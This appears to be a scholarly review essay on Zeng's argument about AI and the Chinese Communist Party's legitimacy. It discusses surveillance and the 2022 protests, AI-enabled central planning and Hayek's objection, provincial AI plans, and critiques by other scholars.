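The data in *AI-tocracy* end before the most serious recent test, the November 2022 protests against the "zero-COVID" lockdowns. People protested in several cities, many of them holding blank sheets of paper, and some made political demands. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that a surveillance system designed to pick out individuals struggled against a crowd with a shared grievance. On 7 December the government announced its biggest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some protesters.

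This fits Zeng's view quite well. The state had an enormous surveillance system and still had to change an unpopular policy. But the Party survived, and a government that can drop a bad policy and then punish some of the people who complained about it may be quite durable.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue more generally that when a system scores people by how dangerous they are predicted to be, someone has to decide how high a score should prompt police action. A low threshold catches more opponents but also many innocent people, who may become opponents as a result, while a high threshold misses real opponents. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and expect governments to alternate between the two errors, tightening control before sensitive dates and loosening it after a backlash.

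They say that better AI can't remove the problem because real opponents are so rare. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of shoppers and kitchen knives, but this claim is too strong. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces about 10,000 false alarms. If it wrongly flags one in 100,000, it produces about ten, which the police can easily check. Better accuracy can therefore make the problem much smaller, even if some trade-off always remains.

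Their better argument is that such accuracy is hard to achieve in politics. People change their slang, leave their phones at home and stop doing whatever the system is built to detect. Local officials hide incidents or exaggerate threats, depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. As a result, some of the data used to train a model is deliberately misleading.

But their Chinese examples don't show much about thresholds. Leaders chose to impose the lockdowns, which would have been unpopular even with a perfectly accurate health code. Officials gave the depositors in Henan red codes to stop them from protesting, which was an abuse of the system rather than a statistical error.

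Anastasopoulos and Lian also disagree with *AI-tocracy* less than the two titles suggest. They accept that AI is good at identifying people the police already know, but doubt that it can find unknown opponents among millions. Facial recognition can reduce local protests without predicting anything, because people who expect the police to recognise them may stay at home.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests, has continued to find more of them as digital control has deepened. Many are about unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution, which surveillance does nothing to solve. The rising count could partly reflect better recording, and it can't show how many protests there would have been without the cameras. Facial recognition may well prevent some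 protests while other causes push the total up.

### Could AI rescue central planning?

Zeng's argument about ideology starts from the awkward position of a Party that is supposed to lead China to communism but became successful by moving towards markets, which produced great inequality. Under Mao, the planned economy had failed because people had little motive to work hard when their pay did not depend on their effort, and because planners could not process information as quickly as a market does.

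Zeng thinks AI might one day solve both problems. If machines produce enough for everyone, it no longer matters whether people want to work. Super AI, if anyone ever builds it, might also predict what people will need and plan production faster than a market could respond. The Party would then no longer need capitalist methods to deliver the wealth and equality that socialism promises.

He quotes Richard Liu, the founder of the online retailer JD.com (Jingdong), who said in 2017 that communism "can be truly achieved in our generation". Robots would do all the work, the government would distribute the wealth they created, and the state could nationalise every company. China would need only one e-commerce company. (Liu didn't say which.)

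Liu's account leaves out the hard political problem of sharing the wealth. Robots can make a country rich without making it equal, because somebody owns the robots. For everyone to benefit, a government has to take the wealth from its owners and distribute it, and AI gives officials no reason to do this instead of keeping the wealth themselves.

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek objected to central planning on the grounds that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers will wait for a delivery, and a mechanic knows that a machine can run for another month. Much of this knowledge is never written down, and some of it doesn't exist until somebody tries to sell something and finds out whether people want it. Prices let people act on such knowledge without sending it to a central office. A faster computer helps only with the information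 it receives, so Zeng's point about speed answers only part of Hayek's objection.

Defenders of planning can point to the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who suggested in 1967 that a computer could solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second. Today's planners would also have sensors, payment records and data from online platforms, which capture a lot of knowledge that was local in Hayek's day. Large retailers already use such data to plan their supplies without an internal market. But they rely on prices from the markets around them, and their customers can go elsewhere, so a planner who abolished those markets would lose some of the best data.

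A planner would also depend on information from people with reasons to mislead it. A factory manager who wants an easy target can understate what the factory can produce, however powerful the computer is. Anastasopoulos and Lian make a similar point about surveillance, where AI can make bad information from officials look authoritative. Sensors may expose some of these lies, but Zeng describes departments that won't share camera footage, which gives little reason to expect honest data from the whole economy.

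The 2017 AI plan also did not try to replace the market. It lists "Market-Dominant" as a basic principle and tells officials to follow market rules and let companies choose their technology, according to DigiChina's translation. China's AI boom since then came through companies competing for customers.

Zeng admits that the prospect is remote. Even so, he argues, discussing it has propaganda value for the Party today. Many Chinese liberals regard communism and central planning as relics, and others think them hopelessly utopian. Discussing them together with robots and supercomputers makes them sound more modern.

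That is plausible, but Zeng's evidence is thin. He cites an opinion piece in *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, whose writer hoped the discussion would help the public understand and support communism. The piece doesn't show whether any readers changed their minds. Zeng also notes that Liu's remarks caused controversy, partly because people were already worried about the future of private business. Talk of nationalising every company may please some socialists, but it may also frighten the entrepreneurs the AI boom depends on.

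### What would count against the argument

Zeng never says how to measure legitimacy, which makes his argument hard to refute. By his account, AI helps the Party if the AI industry booms and the country stays calm, and hurts it if unemployment leads to unrest, but he offers no way to weigh the gains against the harm if both occur. This is acceptable in a framework, but readers can't use it to judge whether the Party's gamble on AI is succeeding.

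The available numbers don't show whether AI strengthens Party rule. Industry figures only measure sales. Protest counts reflect what people dare to do, so a city with few protests may be full of satisfied people or frightened ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the economist Timur Kuran's term "preference falsification" for pretending to support a government while privately resenting it. Surveillance probably encourages this, so the better it works, the less anyone, including the country's leaders, can learn from outward calm.

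Researchers could better test whether AI strengthens Party rule by using surveys that hide individual answers. In a list experiment, for example, people say only how many statements they agree with, and half of them get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with that statement. If support for the Party held up where AI had destroyed many jobs, that would count against Zeng's argument about stability. If support rose no faster where AI had made people richer, that would count against his argument about growth.

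Zeng's starting point, that repression is not enough to keep the Party in power, needs a different test. The claim would be false if the Party lost most of its support and still ruled for decades through surveillance and force. Iran offers a partial comparison. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 of its provinces, and cameras did not stop them. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that more than 30,000 people may have died. A government can evidently outlast the anger of a very large part of its population, at least for a while. But Zeng says only that surveillance cannot "guarantee" the Party's survival, which almost nothing could. To make the claim testable, he would have to say how long a government can rule without legitimacy before it falls.

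## How other scholars used and disputed the article

Writers on China and AI often use the term "digital authoritarianism" for authoritarian governments' use of digital technology to watch, persuade and control people. Zeng uses it only once in the manuscript, in a footnote describing the scholar Nicholas Wright's view that AI is strengthening China's digital authoritarianism and therefore its position in the global competition with liberal democracies. The term suits Wright better than Zeng, who is at least as interested in growth, jobs and ideology as in control.

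### Surveillance data and research

Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, cite Zeng's article and three other works for the claim that democracies on average have stricter rules on surveillance and data sharing than autocracies. The claim is a small part of Zeng's argument, but much of theirs depends on it. They ask whether an authoritarian state can lead the world in AI research, since scientists usually do better work where they can talk and read freely.

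Their model has three actors: the regime, the public and technology companies. The regime stays in power through repression, censorship, surveillance and public spending. Surveillance produces data, which the government can give to companies as a kind of subsidy. The companies use the data to build better AI, and the state uses some of that AI for more surveillance, which produces more data.

Censorship has the opposite effect because it makes information harder to get. Researchers have slower connections to foreign websites, and they may never learn that a censored article exists. In 2013 Peking University reportedly charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the domestic internet and $14.50 for the whole web. Psychology experiments also found that people lost interest in a task for its own sake when they thought someone was watching in order to control them. Karpa and colleagues infer that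 close monitoring in Chinese universities leads researchers to produce more work, but less original work.

They support this with two rankings of research institutions for 2015 to 2019. China had 13 of the top 20 institutions by number of AI publications (their text says 14, but their table lists 13), but only one of the top 20 by publications in a set of prestigious science journals. The second ranking is a poor measure of AI research. It puts the US National Institutes of Health, a medical research agency, in tenth place, and it leaves out conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their best work. That work includes a 2012 paper that Karpa and colleagues credit, along with three earlier publications, with the deep learning breakthrough.

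They don't say which effect will be stronger. China gains if progress depends on more data, and the United States gains if it depends on new ideas. Like Zeng, they rely partly on Kai-Fu Lee for the claim that data is important, and they quote the same sentence from his book, so their agreement with Zeng on this point is not independent support. They also report that local officials have little reason to share data for research on self-driving cars or speech recognition, and fear getting into trouble if they do. The data subsidy therefore works mainly for surveillance products. Zeng's account of departments that won't share their records would have supported this point, but they cite him only on the loose rules.

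DeepSeek's success fits neither half of the model well, because its researchers succeeded despite censorship and did so with a language model, for which police camera footage is of little use.

### What rulers want from the technology

Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues do not cite Zeng in *How Authoritarianism Transforms* (2023), but they ask a similar question about dictatorships in general. They start from a dictator's wish to know what people are doing, influence their behaviour and shape their beliefs, then identify seven areas in which digital tools could change how dictatorships work: the make-up of the elite, institutions, relations between state and society, the buying of support, repression, legitimacy and the regime's reach abroad.

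Schlumberger and colleagues fill some gaps in Zeng's article. They expect technical experts to gain influence at the expense of older security chiefs who ran networks of informants, which could create new problems for the ruler. Zeng gave a similar warning in a 2016 article, that data might upset the balance of power inside the regime. Zeng presents Guangzhou's fast business licences as an improvement for the public. Schlumberger and colleagues add a less innocent explanation for such online services, which is compatible with Zeng's: they also collect data and make a government look modern and responsive.

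Their predictions are bolder than Zeng's. They expect fewer mass demonstrations once digital surveillance is "perfected", although people in China had protested against lockdowns seven months before they published. They could reply that China's surveillance was not yet perfect, but they could say the same after any protest, so no protest could disprove their prediction.

They also use "dictator" as shorthand for the whole ruling elite acting as one, which leaves little room for the quarrelling departments in Zeng's account. This is a problem when they discuss social credit, the Chinese schemes that reward or punish people for their conduct. They describe a score that can decide whether someone gets a loan or is allowed to fly, but then concede that the schemes differ between provinces, still need human staff and do not feed into a single central data set.

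Papagianneas (2023), in *Smart Governance in China's Political-Legal System*, does not cite Zeng's article either. Zeng mostly discusses what AI might one day do for communist ideology, while Papagianneas argues that the ideology already makes officials want AI, because Chinese Marxism includes a strong belief that government should be scientific and that people can be moulded. A machine that measures everything is very attractive to people who think good decisions follow from precise measurement. In 2019 Cui Yadong, a former president of Shanghai's high court, said that AI would turn justice into a real science.

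Papagianneas analysed 120 Chinese academic articles published between 2014 and 2021 to see how far these ideas shape debate in China. The articles are better evidence on ideology than the single newspaper opinion piece Zeng relies on, but they only show how scholars write, and some scholars may use vocabulary that officials like to make a practical proposal more acceptable. Other research he discusses suggests simpler motives. AI gives the heads of courts more information about their judges, and it gives judges a lighter workload and something else to blame for a decision. Governments without any Marxist tradition also like numerical targets, as he acknowledges, so ideology probably adds to an enthusiasm that would have existed anyway.

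### Provincial plans

The best test of Zeng's claim about local governments is Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh's *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2024), which used 580 provincial policy documents to compare the provinces' AI plans with the central government's 2017 plan. It cites Zeng's article twice, a little inconsistently. The introduction lists the article as an example of work that focuses on AI's strategic importance, although Zeng says the race with the United States is often irrelevant to local officials. Later, the paper cites Zeng more accurately for the point that provinces support AI because they want regional growth.

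Their results support Zeng. The central plan contains 14 references to competition between countries and eight to national security, while the roughly two dozen provincial plans together contain only 11 and four. When officials in Anhui wrote about competition, they meant competition with other provinces. The provinces were also much less interested than the centre in basic theory, and preferred research that companies could apply. Word counts are a crude measure, and provincial officials have little reason to discuss foreign policy in a plan for attracting companies. But the difference in research priorities matters in practice, because the centre had made breakthroughs in basic theory one of its main goals.

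Khanal and colleagues also add up the provinces' 2020 targets for the core AI industry. The total is 432 billion yuan, almost three times the national target of 150 billion, but it is less reliable evidence of local enthusiasm than it seems. Beijing, which contributes 112 billion, did not issue its plan until May 2023, so its 2020 "target" is an estimate worked back from a later figure. The figures for Zhejiang, Chongqing and Hubei are similar estimates. Without these four, the total falls to 242 billion. Shanghai's 100 billion covers what it calls the "important" AI industry, which may not be the same as the core industry. Leaving that out too brings the total to 142 billion, just below the national target. However, many provinces set no target, so those that did were still promising a great deal.

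By May 2023 seven provinces and regions had not issued an AI plan, including Xinjiang, where police were using some of the most intrusive surveillance in the country. Provincial AI plans are therefore a good guide to industrial policy but not to policing. Khanal and colleagues confirm that local governments have their own economic reasons for promoting AI, but they do not show that the security services are equally hard for Beijing to direct.

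### Zeng's later work

Zeng developed the argument further in the Chatham House interview with Horton in January 2021, where they discussed some drawbacks that get less attention in the article. More than 20 cities had adopted AI policies, including tax cuts for companies, and Zeng warned that this could lead to waste and duplicated effort. He also doubted that China was producing many genuine innovations that the world market wanted.

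In the interview, Zeng also discussed exports of Chinese systems for governing, which the article hardly mentions. He thought Western countries would refuse them on security grounds, but that governments more willing to give up privacy for control might buy them. He cited Russian and Iranian interest in the Great Firewall as an example. His forecast was cautious, since Karpa and colleagues reported later that year that China was already exporting surveillance technology to other authoritarian countries. By 2025 Weber was warning that newer Chinese technologies could help Beijing export its way of governing as well.

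Eleven days after the interview, the journal *Global Policy* published Zeng's *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2021) online. Zeng argues there that the 2017 AI plan raised existing local projects to the national level, so that China's AI policy developed from the bottom up. In 2020 he had said only that local governments and companies carried out the plan. The 2021 claim is stronger, and it is hard to reconcile with the interview, in which he called the provincial and industrial efforts before 2017 "minimal", because minimal efforts would have left the plan little to raise.

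The findings of Khanal and colleagues fall between these two views. Some local governments had AI projects before the 2017 plan, but many more policies followed it, and by May 2023 more than 500 local policies had AI in their titles. The central government evidently did more than endorse existing local projects.

Zeng also argues in the *Global Policy* article that foreign analysts vastly exaggerate both Beijing's ability to coordinate AI development and China's progress. The claim about coordination has held up fairly well, but a country can evidently produce a very good company without a well-coordinated plan. DeepSeek's model matched the frontier four years later, so the claim about progress has not held up.

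Later in 2021, Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* examined how Chinese leaders talk about AI. "Securitization" means presenting an issue as a security threat to win support for acting on it. Zeng argues that the central government does this with AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, and that old anxieties about China's technological weakness make the message persuasive. But he thinks securitization could also make China more inward-looking and nationalistic, and so damage the AI industry it is supposed to help.

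The provincial plans cast some doubt on the claim that talk of national security mobilised local officials, because they contain only four references to it. The officials may have agreed with the message but had no use for it in documents about industry. But the promise of regional growth explains their actions well enough.

Zeng brought these subjects together in a 125-page book in 2022, then wrote about China's role in global AI governance with Jing Cheng in *Shaping AI's Future?* (Cheng and Zeng 2023). Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, one of the translators of the 2017 AI plan, reviewed the 2022 book, and several of his criticisms also apply to the 2020 article.

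Creemers (2023), in a review of *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics*, finds the case for a bottom-up strategy convincing but thinks Zeng draws too sharp a contrast between central and local control. Large policies in China often develop through "call and response", in which the centre gives a general instruction, localities experiment, and the centre reacts. Creemers adds that digital policy was becoming more centralised, so Zeng's argument might not last.

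The 2020 article is less exposed to this criticism than the book. Zeng writes there that Beijing's power to coordinate "should not be exaggerated", which leaves room for considerable central influence. The warning about centralisation was still sound, as the central government's 2025 rules on cameras and facial recognition show. But local officials have to carry out such rules, and central rule-making has grown faster than central control over local practice. Zeng's argument therefore holds up better for local practice than for rule-making.

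Creemers also notes that the book does not discuss the technology thoroughly or include detailed case studies, although he accepts that Zeng did not set out to do either. These gaps are more serious in the article, because Zeng uses technical claims as evidence there. Someone checking how the systems worked would probably have questioned the figure of 30 million cameras in Beijing.

### Companies and their users

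Creemers also complains that Zeng says too little about private companies, which produce and hold the vast majority of the data on Chinese citizens that AI systems could use. The central authorities have struggled to get this data. Zeng writes that a 2015 national security law gave the security services "full access to the relevant data", but a legal right does not give officials a working connection to a company's servers, or staff who can interpret what is on them. A company could also give the police the "full cooperation" that Zeng describes on individual requests and still resist handing over its whole database, which is worth a lot of money.

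More recent work gives companies a larger part. Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes censorship that spans the public and private domains and now relies on powerful AI systems. Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo go further in their book *Governing Digital China*. As Hendrix (2026), in *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, explains, they argue that companies such as Tencent and Alibaba have become essential partners of the state, and that citizens also influence how both the platforms and the state respond to their needs. They call this "popular corporatism". (Corporatism usually means that a state governs partly through large organisations, such as business associations or trade unions.)

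This usefully corrects two of Zeng's claims. A partner the state can't do without has some bargaining power, even if it contains a Party committee and would lose an open conflict with the state. Users' ability to influence platforms and officials is another reason to doubt Zeng's "weak civil awareness". They may tolerate a lot of surveillance because they like the services that come with it, and complain when the services get worse or the surveillance becomes too obvious.

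Popular corporatism probably explains ordinary digital life in China better than it explains policing. A company that annoys its users can lose them to a competitor, and officials have reason to act when millions of people are angry about the same product, as they did over the cameras that monitored pupils' emotions. The people whom Xinjiang's police platform flagged could not switch to a competitor, and complaining could have made things worse for them.
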